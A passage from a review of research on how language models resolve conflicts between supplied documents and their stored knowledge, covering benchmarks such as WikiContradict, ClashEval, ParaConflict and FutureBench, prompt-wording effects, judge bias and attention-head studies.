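| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |

Conflicting opinions are the type closest to what WikiContradict tests, and they were by far the hardest. With the basic prompt, the model gave a balanced summary for only about a third of them. Having the model classify the disagreement first doubled this rate but made its answers slightly worse when there was no conflict. Much of the difficulty is therefore in recognizing what kind of disagreement the sources contain. When tested on classification alone, the models chose the right type for only 53.1% to 65.3% of the queries.

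A model that reported both answers every time could get full marks on WikiContradict, but it would fail on CONFLICTS whenever one source was merely out of date. However, Cattan and colleagues did not ask the models for closed-book answers, so their benchmark does not measure receptiveness either.

*Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents ConfRAG, a larger benchmark that tests how well models organise and explain contradictory material. ConfRAG contains 1,814 real questions, with an average of 9.58 retrieved paragraphs each. The sources explicitly contradict each other for 57.2% of the questions, or about 1,040. The three tasks are answer clustering, answer coverage and reason coverage. Reason coverage concerns the reasons behind the competing answers, which WikiContradict does not grade. Even models such as GPT-4.1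 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both newer than any model in the original WikiContradict results, showed substantial gaps in performance.

### Whether newer models disclose a disagreement

In *ConflictScore*, Liu and colleagues tested even newer models on real web pages. They chose 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, for which the retrieved pages disagree. They gave each model the pages and asked for a three-paragraph report on the subject instead of asking the question directly, because a good report should mention the disagreement even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

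A language model then split each report into individual claims and compared every claim with every page. A claim counts as contested if at least one page supports it and at least one contradicts it. A report's score is the percentage of its claims that are contested, so a report with four contested claims out of six scores 67%, and lower scores are better. A page counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. Pages on both sides of a dispute can therefore support a qualified claim such as "most people should be vaccinated, with some medical exceptions", so that it isn't counted as contested.

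| Average share of contested claims | Basic prompt | Brief advice to hedge | Detailed rules on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

About half of the claims were contested, and instructions to acknowledge disagreement made almost no difference. The scoring may partly explain why these results look worse than those from WikiContradict, where a similar instruction greatly raised Llama-3-70B's score. If a report states that one source recommends something and another advises against it, the program may split this into two one-sided claims and count both as contested, even though the report disclosed the disagreement. Liu and colleagues suggest this as a reason the detailed rules did not help more. Their figures therefore do not mean that the models concealed half of the disagreements.

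A second measure is the average share of relevant pages that contradict a claim. For GPT-5.4 mini with the basic prompt, it was 14.6% across all claims, which implies roughly 28% or less for the contested ones. When the pages disagreed, the reports mostly made claims that more pages supported than contradicted.

Luo and colleagues studied a different kind of conflict, in which a user unknowingly supplies a false document. They tested what GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro tell that user. A language model wrote the documents, which contradict facts that the tested models know, so the results do not show how models handle disagreements between real sources.

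Besides the multiple-choice test, the researchers gave the models realistic writing tasks based on 86 questions. In one, a patient with a stab wound needs fluid drained from around his heart, but the document recommends draining his chest cavity. The user asks for help with either personal study notes or an emergency department's treatment protocol. Another model, Opus 4.8, judged whether each response carried out the task, pointed out the conflict and corrected the false claim.

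The models differed more in how they responded than the multiple-choice results suggest. GPT-5.4 usually carried out the task, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others, but it was less likely to point out the problem when it did comply. Only these two carried out tasks less often when the stakes were higher. The other three did so about equally often whether the text was for private notes or for an official document.

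Refusals usually included useful information. Of the 74 refusals the researchers read, only nine gave the user nothing, and about 60% cited concerns about clinical accuracy. Some models offered to write a corrected version or included one in the reply.

The five models nearly always disclosed a conflict when the false claim was among the least plausible, but did so about a quarter of the time when it was among the most plausible. When the document looked more formal, the models also attributed statements to it less clearly. They occasionally reported a conflict in correct documents, though much less often than in false ones.

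## Familiarity, plausibility and model size

The plausibility of a false claim affects both whether a model accepts it and whether the model warns the user about it. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this by making the answers in real documents wrong by controlled amounts, and also measured how sure models were of their own answers. Other researchers have studied the effects of model size and of how common a fact is in the training data.

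### Small and large errors

Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o write over 1,200 questions from web pages about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. Each question comes with a document that contains the answer. For doses, records and news figures, they multiplied the right number by each of ten factors from 0.1 to 10. They moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically. In that order, Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface, and Miami became Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme.

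The larger the change, the less often the models adopted the document's answer. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. The right answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. It switched to the document's figure when that was the correct 30 mg or a false 45 mg, but stayed with 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

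Distance from the reference answer is only a rough measure of plausibility, however. In one item, the reference answer for the Olympic record in 10,000-metre speed skating is 49.45 seconds, which would require an average speed of about 730 km/h. Ten times that figure, just over eight minutes, is more believable, and GPT-4o accepted it.

The researchers then looked at questions where only one of the two answers, the stored one or the document's, was right:

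| Model | Only stored answer right: kept it | Only stored answer right: adopted document's | Only stored answer right: gave neither | Only document right: adopted its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
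| Llama-3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o accepted wrong ones about twice as often. Claude Opus was therefore better at telling the two apart, and not simply more attached to its stored answers. (Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o. These are half the rates in the table, apparently because the calculation also counts the questions on which the document was right.)

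GPT-4o's memorization ratio on the wrong documents works out at 35%, and Claude Opus's at 65%. Both are far higher than the ratio Xie and colleagues found for GPT-4 when it was given only contradicting passages, perhaps because many of the altered values were absurd and the unaltered text contained clues to the right answer.

Adding four related documents to the prompt made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt the wrong answer. GPT-4o's rate fell from 58.2% to 38.3% in this experiment, and Claude Opus's from 28.7% to 23.7%. But Claude Opus also adopted correct answers less often, dropping from 90.1% to 77.8%.

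### How sure the model is

Three of the models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, can output the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) they generate. Wu and colleagues asked these models each question without a document and averaged the logarithms of the answer's token probabilities. They used this average as a measure of the model's confidence in its stored answer.

Models adopted the document's answer less often when they were more confident in their own. Each 10-point rise in confidence lowered the adoption rate by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

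The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their stored answers were right. Llama-3's average confidence was 73%, but it answered only 23% of the questions correctly without a document. GPT-4o was better calibrated, with an average confidence of 68% and an accuracy of 47%.

Even so, comparing confidence levels helped to decide which answer to use. The researchers ranked the model's answers without a document by confidence, ranked its answers with a document separately, and for each question used whichever answer ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions with one right source from 61.5% to 75.4%. It also meant that wrong stored answers were kept about four times as often, though this had been rare before.

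### How common the fact is

A fact that appears often in a model's training data should be harder to override with a contradicting prompt. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested this with prompts that state a false capital, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask for the capital. They paired every country with every other country's capital, making nearly 63,000 prompts. Most of their models were from the Pythia family, whose training data is public, so they could count how often each name appeared in it.

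The models gave the real capital more often when the country was common in the training data. They also accepted the false capital less often when that city was common in the data, so Beijing worked less well as a false answer than Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. A firm link between Beijing and China may make the city a less likely answer for any other country.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2026 on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They estimated how common each country's name is from a general list of word frequencies, because most of these models' training data is not public. Of the 31 models, 17 clearly gave the real capital more often for common countries. For example, Pythia-12B gave it 10.9% of the time for the rarest tenth of countries and 74.5% of the time for the most common tenth.

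The effect vanished in the largest Qwen3 models. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these models may have trained on so much text that they store even rare facts firmly. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia. The researchers also note that their word list may not match Qwen3's training data.

There is a simpler explanation for Qwen3-14B, which almost never gave the real capital. Its rate was between 0.3% and 2.4% for every group of countries, which leaves little room for frequency to matter. The version without post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is better evidence. It gave the real capital 21% to 32% of the time, and no more often for common countries than for rare ones. (In Jeripity Venkata's tests, popularity also made little difference to most models with a single passage, but more once a model had committed to its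 answer.)

### Larger models and missing knowledge

Fouilhé and colleagues also tested five other kinds of fact from ParaConflict, a set of conflicts that Li, Chen and Tong (2025) built in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* to study what happens inside models. For each kind, they calculated a rank correlation between model size and how often the model kept its stored answer. A value of 1 would mean that a larger model always kept its stored answers more often than a smaller one, and 0 would mean no relation.

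| Kind of fact | Stored answer won (average of 31 models) | Rank correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | 58% | 0.43 |
| Capital city | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book's author | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company founder | 7% | 0.81 |
| All six | 24% | 0.53 |

Larger models favoured memory over contradicting statements for every kind of fact, partly because they knew more of the facts. When the researchers asked for the same facts without a contradicting statement, Pythia's accuracy rose from 13% in the smallest model to 53% in the largest. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named no authors correctly, so their apparent receptiveness on those questions was due to missing knowledge.

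Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of them. These two kinds of fact also have the weakest correlations with model size, which suggests that much of the strong correlation for other kinds of fact comes from differences in what the models know.

Some small models also copy names from the prompt regardless of the sentence's meaning. The researchers changed the false statement to a denial, such as "The capital of Poland is not London". The smallest Pythia model preferred the named city 96% of the time after the false statement and 97% after the denial. For the largest, the figure fell from 51% to 9%. The smallest model's high score for adopting the supplied answer is therefore not evidence that it accepted the claim.

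The trend with size is uneven within model families. Pythia-2.8B kept the real capital more often than the 6.9B and 12B versions, and larger Pythia models kept their stored answers about company headquarters less often.

The effect of post-training differed between model families. In Qwen3, it lowered the stored answer's win rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points. In Ministral-3, compared with the base versions, the rate was 20.9 points higher in the Instruct versions, which are trained to follow instructions, and 5.0 points lower in the Reasoning versions. The difference between families was largest for book authors in the 8-billion-parameter models, where the rate fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3 and rose by 61.6 in Ministral-3 Instruct.

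These figures may not reflect how the models behave in ordinary use. To treat all the models alike, the researchers gave them plain text without the formatting normally used with chat models, and allowed only ten tokens for a written answer. A reasoning model normally generates far more than that before it answers.

### Coherent passages, filler and phrasing

ParaConflict presents each false claim in two versions, a single sentence and a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborates on it. All 31 models adopted the false answer more often when given the passage, which supports Xie and colleagues' explanation of their results. The median rise was 19 percentage points. GPT-2 medium rose by only one point because it already adopted the false answer 94% of the time with the single sentence, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model rose from 39% to 97%.

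Factors other than coherence can also produce such a rise. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false capital and the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the false capital 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same text had mixed effects outside the Pythia family and lowered the rate by 38.8 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. Stating the false capital twice raised the rate to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. This fits the finding by Schuster and colleagues that models respond strongly to repetition.

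The wording of the question mattered even more. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital when the prompt ended with "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". Differences between wordings grew with model size in Pythia, from 23 points in the smallest model to 90 in the largest, but were at most 16 points in GPT-2.

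The frequency results for Qwen3-14B came from the question-and-answer wording, with which the model almost never gave its stored answers. Frequency could therefore still affect this model's answers with other wordings. A ranking of models based on one wording could also change with another.

### Whether larger models resist or yield

Longpre and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models rely more on memory. Su and colleagues concluded from *CONFLICTBANK* that larger models are instead more susceptible to contradicting evidence. In the Llama2 family, the average memorization ratio fell by 5.12 percentage points from the 7B to the 13B model, and by another 6.37 from 13B to 70B.

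This result comes from the test with one supporting and one contradicting passage, so the prompt also contained the model's stored answer. A model could find that answer there without recalling it, which removes a larger model's advantage in recall. Su and colleagues also kept only questions that each model could answer, so missing knowledge did not make small models look receptive.

The order of the passages matters too. Su and colleagues found that larger models tended to favour the later passage. With the contradicting passage last, Llama2-70B's ratio was about 17 points below Llama2-7B's. A model that always chose the later passage would have a ratio of 50% when the order is random. A fall towards 50% could therefore mean that position had more influence on the larger models, and not that they found the contradicting evidence more convincing. (The inconsistent figures for Llama2-70B in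 this test also make the size of the fall uncertain.)

The style of the passages may explain part of the disagreement. *CONFLICTBANK* uses generated passages, while the studies that found more reliance on memory mainly used swapped names or single false sentences. Fouilhé and colleagues tested Qwen3 base models with both single false sentences and coherent passages. With a single false sentence, the smallest model adopted the false answer 89% of the time and the largest 40%. With a coherent passage, models of every size did so 95% to 97% of the time. A coherent passage can remove the effect of size, but this does not explain why the effect would reverse.

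The effect of model size can reverse between tasks, even for the same models. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on factual questions and on programming. On questions about capitals and Olympic winners, the larger models kept their stored answers more often. For programming, the researchers told each model that a function or operator in its own solution was now deprecated (no longer recommended), or that a new function had replaced the old one. The 3B and 8B models followed this information more often than the 1B model, though all three mostly kept using the old code.

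Ability may explain the difference. To accept a false claim about a country's capital, a model only has to copy a name, but to avoid a deprecated function it has to find another way to solve the problem. A small model that repeats its old code may be unable to write an alternative. If so, the effect of size on receptiveness depends partly on how hard the new information is to use.

### The competition inside the network

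A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. These components carry information from earlier words to the position where the model is about to write. Some heads bring in the answer stated in the prompt, while others help retrieve the answer stored in the model.

Yu and colleagues calculated how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B raised the score of the real capital relative to the false one. They took one head that strongly favoured the real capital and reversed its effect by multiplying its output by −0.7. The model then gave the false capital 86.2% of the time, up from 26%, and the real one 4% of the time, down from 43%. Strengthening the head had much less effect, with the model giving the real capital only 50% of the time.

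This head seems to deal with geography rather than memory in general. The words it promotes most are largely geographical, and the same change did not work on a broader set of facts, where the model gave both the stored and the supplied answers less often.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, found groups of such heads, which they call memory heads and context heads, in the middle and later layers. They suggest that the two have mutually exclusive roles. Switching off selected heads in eight models raised the average use of stored capitals from 49.7% to 93.7%, while switching off a different selection raised the use of supplied capitals from 50.3% to 88.8%. Unlike the single head in Pythia, the heads they identified using capitals also affected answers about other subjects, such as official languages.

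They also gave GPT-2 XL one statement supporting its stored answer and another contradicting it. The model chose the stored answer 97.6% of the time, but mostly by copying it from the supporting statement instead of retrieving it from memory. At least in this model, tests with two passages involve a different process from tests with one.

Li and colleagues dispute that heads have fixed roles. They switched off heads in Gemma-2b one at a time and picked the four whose removal most raised the probability of the false answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence. When the prompt contained a coherent passage instead, removing two of these four lowered that probability. The effect of removing one head changed from +0.13 to −0.17, which means that the head worked against the supplied answer when given the single sentence but favoured it when given the passage.

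Changes to several heads can also cancel out. With a coherent false passage, the probability of the stored answer was 0.03. Switching off the most useful head raised it to 0.12, and switching off the top three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that a change in an early layer alters the input to later heads, and therefore their behavior.

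The studies agree more on where in the network one answer becomes more probable than the other. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In every model family, the probabilities of the stored and supplied answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. In GPT-2 XL, Jin and colleagues found that attention heads retrieved the answer mainly in the last 24 of its 48 layers.

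Bae and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would follow memory or the prompt. These classifiers, too, were most accurate in the later layers. But a classifier trained on factual questions did little better than chance on programming tasks in most layers, though its accuracy peaked at 80.65% in the 8B model. The signs that a model is about to follow the prompt therefore seem to differ between tasks. These methods also show only which layers make a preference readable, and earlier layers may already have done much of the computation that produces it.

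## How the prompt decides which source wins

Fouilhé and colleagues found that rewording a question could make a model answer with the real capital instead of the false one in its prompt. A prompt can also state which source the model should use. Several researchers have varied that instruction while keeping the question and passage the same, and some models went from nearly always following the passage to rarely following it.

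### Five tasks built on the same conflict

Sun and colleagues took questions with competing answers from WikiContradict and a larger set, ConflictQA. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it had one firm answer. This turns a conflict between two passages into a conflict with the model's memory, because one passage agrees with the model and the other contradicts it. The pool contained about 13,700 questions, so few can be from WikiContradict, which has 253. Filtering left 7,250 questions for GPT-5.2 and only 177 for OLMo2-7B.

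The passages have three levels of plausibility. Suppose a model's prior answer is that a boulder thrown out by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. One passage supports this answer. A plausible contradiction, taken from the original data, attributes the grooves to the pull of Mars's gravity. An implausible one, written by GPT-4o, attributes them to a dance party.

The researchers used these passages in five tasks:

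| Task | Text supplied | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | One passage | The sentence in the passage that answers the question |
| Passage only | One passage | The passage's answer |
| Own knowledge only | One passage, which the model should ignore | The stored answer |
| Knowledge and passage combined | One contradicting passage | Both answers |
| Retrieval | One agreeing and one contradicting passage | Both answers |

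Every task except extraction was multiple choice, with four options. Contradiction did little harm in extraction, where the model only has to copy a sentence. It did the most harm when the model had to ignore the passage:

| Correct answers, own knowledge only | Agreeing passage | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 33.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% | 62.5% |
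| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.7% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 18.4% | 51.4% |
| OLMo2-13B | 57.5% | 31.6% | 50.4% |
| OLMo2-7B | 55.7% | 11.9% | 31.2% |

The prompt told the models to "ignore everything given to you", yet GPT-5.2 scored 55.5 points lower when the passage plausibly contradicted it. The baseline in the first column may be too high, because a model could copy the right answer from the agreeing passage. That does not affect the 38-point gap between GPT-5.2's results with plausible and implausible contradictions.

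With the opposite instruction, to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 still lost about 31 points when the passage was implausible. Sun and colleagues call this the largest such loss, but their own results show Qwen2.5-14B falling further, from 87.4% to 41.6%. A plausible contradiction cost Qwen2.5-14B only 17 points. These two models therefore tended to use believable passages and disregard absurd ones, even when the instruction required the reverse. (Mistral-7B was an exception, scoring higher with implausible passages than with plausible ones.)

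Adding an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right had a similar effect. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 70.2% to 85.5% when the task was to use the passage, and lowered it from 25.7% to 4.1% when the task was to ignore the passage. Stronger wording helped little. When Mistral-7B had to answer from its own knowledge despite a plausible contradiction, its accuracy was 18.5% when the prompt asked it to "try to" comply and 23.1% when the prompt said "MUST".

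The models did worst when they had to give both answers. The retrieval prompt included almost the same instruction as WikiContradict's last template, to reflect contradictory information. With plausible contradictions, four of the open models selected exactly the two right options at most 1.3% of the time. This is hard to see in the main results because they use F1, which combines the share of chosen options that are right with the share of right options that are chosen. A model that picks one of the two right answers and nothing else gets 66.7. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 with plausible contradictions and 66.6 with implausible ones, no better than a model that always picks just one right answer.

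### Telling a model to trust itself

Jeripity Venkata tested simpler conflicts by giving five models 100 PopQA questions, each with one contradicting sentence as the document, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The film's director was Gus Trikonis.) When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five followed the document in essentially every case. When it told them to use their own knowledge, the reported rates of following the document fell to between 6.1% for GPT-5.5 and 70.8% for DeepSeek V3. The second prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, so the drop cannot be attributed solely to the instruction about which source to use.

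These rates leave out answers that matched neither the sentence nor the model's stored answer. The study's separate results for little-known, moderately known and well-known subjects make it possible to work out the full counts:

| Answers to 100 questions, own knowledge | Followed the sentence | Gave the stored answer | Gave neither | Reported rate of following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 77 | 18 | 6.1% |
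| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 61 | 34 | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 45 | 49 | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 40 | 19 | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63 | 26 | 11 | 70.8% |

The instruction stopped GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini from following the sentence, but they did not always give their trained answer instead. Jeripity Venkata writes that Claude gave its trained answer 92.4% of the time, but the counts imply 61%. Some of the other responses may be admissions of ignorance, which would be reasonable, since Gemini answered only 46.2% of the full set of 450 questions correctly without any document.

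GPT-5.5 kept its stored answer far more often than GPT-5.2 did when GPT-5.2 was given plausible passages. Differences in the passages may explain much of this gap, since Jeripity Venkata chose replacement names at random and some were absurd. GPT-5.2 kept its stored answer 71.8% of the time with implausible passages, which is much closer to GPT-5.5's 77 out of 100.

### Checking the passage and trusting the passage

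Developers worried about false passages might ask the model to check them first. Lai and Huang (2026) tested such a prompt in *FutureBench*, using 1,827 questions about events from before the models' training ended. In the baseline prompt, they let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and asked for the answer it believed correct. In the checking prompt, they asked it to judge whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but also told it to use the passage as the "primary basis" for its decision.

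When the passage was false, the checking prompt made all five models adopt the false answer more often. The rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini and from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1. Missing knowledge does not explain the increase, because o4-mini's rate also rose from 21.9% to 82.3% on the 1,139 questions it had answered correctly without a passage. The other three models' rates had less room to rise because they were already about 80% under the baseline prompt.

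The same prompt also made models reject true passages. GPT-5.1's accuracy when given a true passage fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer.

To separate the effect of checking from that of priority, Lai and Huang told the models to prefer the passage without asking for a check. They used 902 questions about later events, which the models mostly could not have known. Adoption rose in all five models. In o4-mini it rose from 82.3% to 97.3%, compared with 95.6% under the checking prompt. The harm therefore seems to come from giving the passage priority, although the prompts also differed in other wording.

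Another prompt included a warning that the passage might be deliberately misleading and an instruction to prioritize the model's own knowledge. With it, each model recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers on the earlier events that it had lost under the checking prompt. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the baseline.

Merely permitting a model to use what it knows can be much less effective. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a test of a Qwen model and a Llama model on questions they had answered correctly without context. When the context contained a wrong fact and the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge, Qwen got only 8.2% right and Llama only 12.0%. Qwen mostly copied the wrong fact, and Llama mostly declined to answer.

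### Why this makes models unreliable judges

A model that grades answers receives a question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded. It should compare the two answers without considering whether the reference is true. This is the passage-only task with the reference in place of the passage, so a model that relies on memory will make the same error. GPT-4o made it when it rejected the toothache advice that matched its reference.

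Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be worse judges, partly because GPT-5.2 lost the most accuracy on the own-knowledge task. But models fail that task by following the supplied text too readily, whereas a biased judge follows it too little. The loss on the passage-only task is more relevant, and GPT-5.2 did better than Qwen2.5-14B on that measure.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen judges. The researchers replaced each reference answer with a wrong one and asked the judge to grade two responses, one matching the new reference and one matching the old. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that rejected both responses would score 50%, and the researchers found that judges often rejected responses that matched the false reference. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6%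 to 95.3%, which suggests that stronger models are not necessarily more prone to the problem.

When the replacement was the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy hardly changed. The judges could therefore follow the grading instructions, and the contradiction with memory caused their failures. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its accuracy loss from 48.7 to 66.2 points with random replacements, but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 points with plausible ones.

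### Answering before seeing the contradiction

A model's earlier answer can also affect how it treats a passage. Jeripity Venkata tested this on all 450 of his questions, with no instruction about which source to prefer. In one version, the prompt quoted the model's closed-book answer ("You said ...") before the contradicting sentence. In another, the answer appeared as the model's own turn in a conversation, and the contradicting sentence came in the next message.

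| Followed the contradicting sentence | Sentence alone | Prompt quotes the model's answer | Model's answer in an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 94.2% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 98.2% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 80.2% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 70.0% | 72.5% |

Jeripity Venkata argues that an answer in the model's own turn creates a real commitment for the closed commercial models, but a quotation does not. However, the conversation version also added the words "New source disagrees" before the sentence, which alerts the model to the conflict and could lower the rate by itself. DeepSeek's large fall is also partly due to hedging, since 25.5% of its replies in that version gave neither answer and it kept its stored answer only about 21% of the time.

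There is other evidence that committing to an answer makes a model less likely to change it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) tested models that received advice after answering a question. They changed their answer 17.2% of the time when they could see their first answer, and 33.2% when the researchers hid it.

Asking for the model's own answer within a single prompt did not have this effect in FutureBench. Lai and Huang told o4-mini to work out its own answer before reading the passage and to keep that answer if the passage contradicted it. It adopted 84.1% of the false answers, compared with 82.3% under the baseline prompt. But this test used the later events, so the model rarely had an answer of its own to keep.

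### Well-known facts

Jeripity Venkata divided his questions into three equal groups by how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page each month. When the sentence appeared alone, popularity made almost no difference except to Llama, which followed it 94.7% of the time for the least-known subjects and 72.0% for the best-known. The difference was larger when the models had already answered:

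| Followed the sentence after answering | Least-known subjects | Best-known subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% |

(The paper's discussion of safety gives GPT-5.5's 94.6% as its rate for well-known facts, but that figure belongs to the least-known group.)

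Jeripity Venkata did not remove questions that a model got wrong without a passage, so part of this gradient may reflect missing knowledge. Llama's results support this possibility. When the prompt quoted Llama's earlier answer, Llama followed the sentence 83.0% of the time if that answer was wrong, but only 56.6% if it was right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

He also warns that some of the contradicting sentences were impossible. In one, Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, was the father of the American politician Rand Paul. In another, *Breaking Bad* was directed by John Farrow, who died decades before the series was made. A model is more likely to spot such an error when it knows the subject well, so the gradient could partly measure how implausible the sentences looked. As a precaution, he removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted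 the contradicting sentence when it appeared alone. Llama's gradient weakened but remained statistically significant.

### Whether three situations reconcile the earlier studies

Jeripity Venkata proposes that earlier studies seem to disagree because they examined three different situations, which he calls regimes. In the first, the model sees one document and nothing prompts it to recall its own answer, so the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the model's answer and the document compete openly, and how well the model knows the fact matters most. In the third, the task determines which source should win. He applies these regimes to four disagreements between studies.

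The first disagreement is between Longpre and colleagues, who found models resistant to evidence that contradicts them, and Xie and colleagues, who found them receptive. He places both studies in the first of the three situations, so that division cannot explain why their results differ. He attributes the difference to the quality of the passages, as Xie and colleagues had already proposed.

The figures he compares are also unsound. He writes that models in the 2021 study ignored the document 47% of the time. The number probably comes from a table in which Chen and colleagues reproduce one of that study's results. In that table, 47% of answers followed the altered passage and 17% kept the original answer.

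The second apparent disagreement is between the finding that models accept a single document contradicting their belief and the finding that they resist it when another document supports that belief. He attributes these findings to different studies, but his reference for one leads to the paper by Xie and colleagues, which reports both. The findings don't contradict each other because they come from two conditions of the same experiment.

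Calling the two-document condition "competition" adds little and groups together two things that may work differently: a supporting passage in the prompt and an answer the model has already given. A model can copy its answer from a supporting passage without recalling it, as Jin and colleagues found with GPT-2 XL, so a preference for that answer may reveal little about how strongly the model remembers the fact.

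The third disagreement is over whether a large number of passages overwhelms the model's own answer. Jeripity Venkata concludes that it does, because Chen and colleagues found low reliance on memory with 50 or 100 passages. But their models relied on memory just as little when the test supplied a single passage. Reliance on memory depended instead on the passages used in training, which Jeripity Venkata's three situations leave out.

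His account best explains the fourth disagreement, in which the same conflict has opposite effects in different tasks. Sun and colleagues had already shown this, and his experiment with two instructions confirms it on newer models and different questions. Instructions also differed between the older studies. Xie and colleagues told models to use the given information "and your knowledge", whereas WikiContradict's single-passage prompts told them to answer from the context, so the instructions alone could explain a difference between those two sets of results.

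Knowing which of the three situations a test belongs to is still not enough to predict its result. Wu and colleagues and Jeripity Venkata both showed models a single contradicting document. Claude Opus adopted the wrong answer in less than a third of cases in Wu and colleagues' study, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the contradicting sentence almost every time in Jeripity Venkata's. The studies used different models, documents and questions, and sorting tests into the three situations does not show which of these differences mattered most.

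## The claim that multimodal models are less receptive

Nearly all the studies described so far gave models only text. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave multimodal models pictures accompanied by false statements, and found that the models usually kept their stored answers. By contrast, it describes text-only models as highly receptive to external knowledge, citing CONFLICTBANK and WikiContradict. It tested no text-only models, so the contrast depends on comparing its results with those of other studies.

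In March 2026, Jia, Du and colleagues published a second version under the same title. They repeat the claim with the same two citations and add results for one more model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The figures for the earlier models are unchanged.

### False statements about real pictures

The MMKC-Bench benchmark has 1,573 items. Each piece of evidence pairs a real picture with text that a language model altered to make it false.

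| What the altered text gets wrong | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what the picture shows | 757 | The text calls the Sydney Opera House the White House |
| A fact about the person or brand shown | 669 | The text moves Elon Musk's birth year from 1971 to 1974 |
| What a gesture, action, expression or symbol means | 147 | The text describes an "OK" gesture as a rejection |

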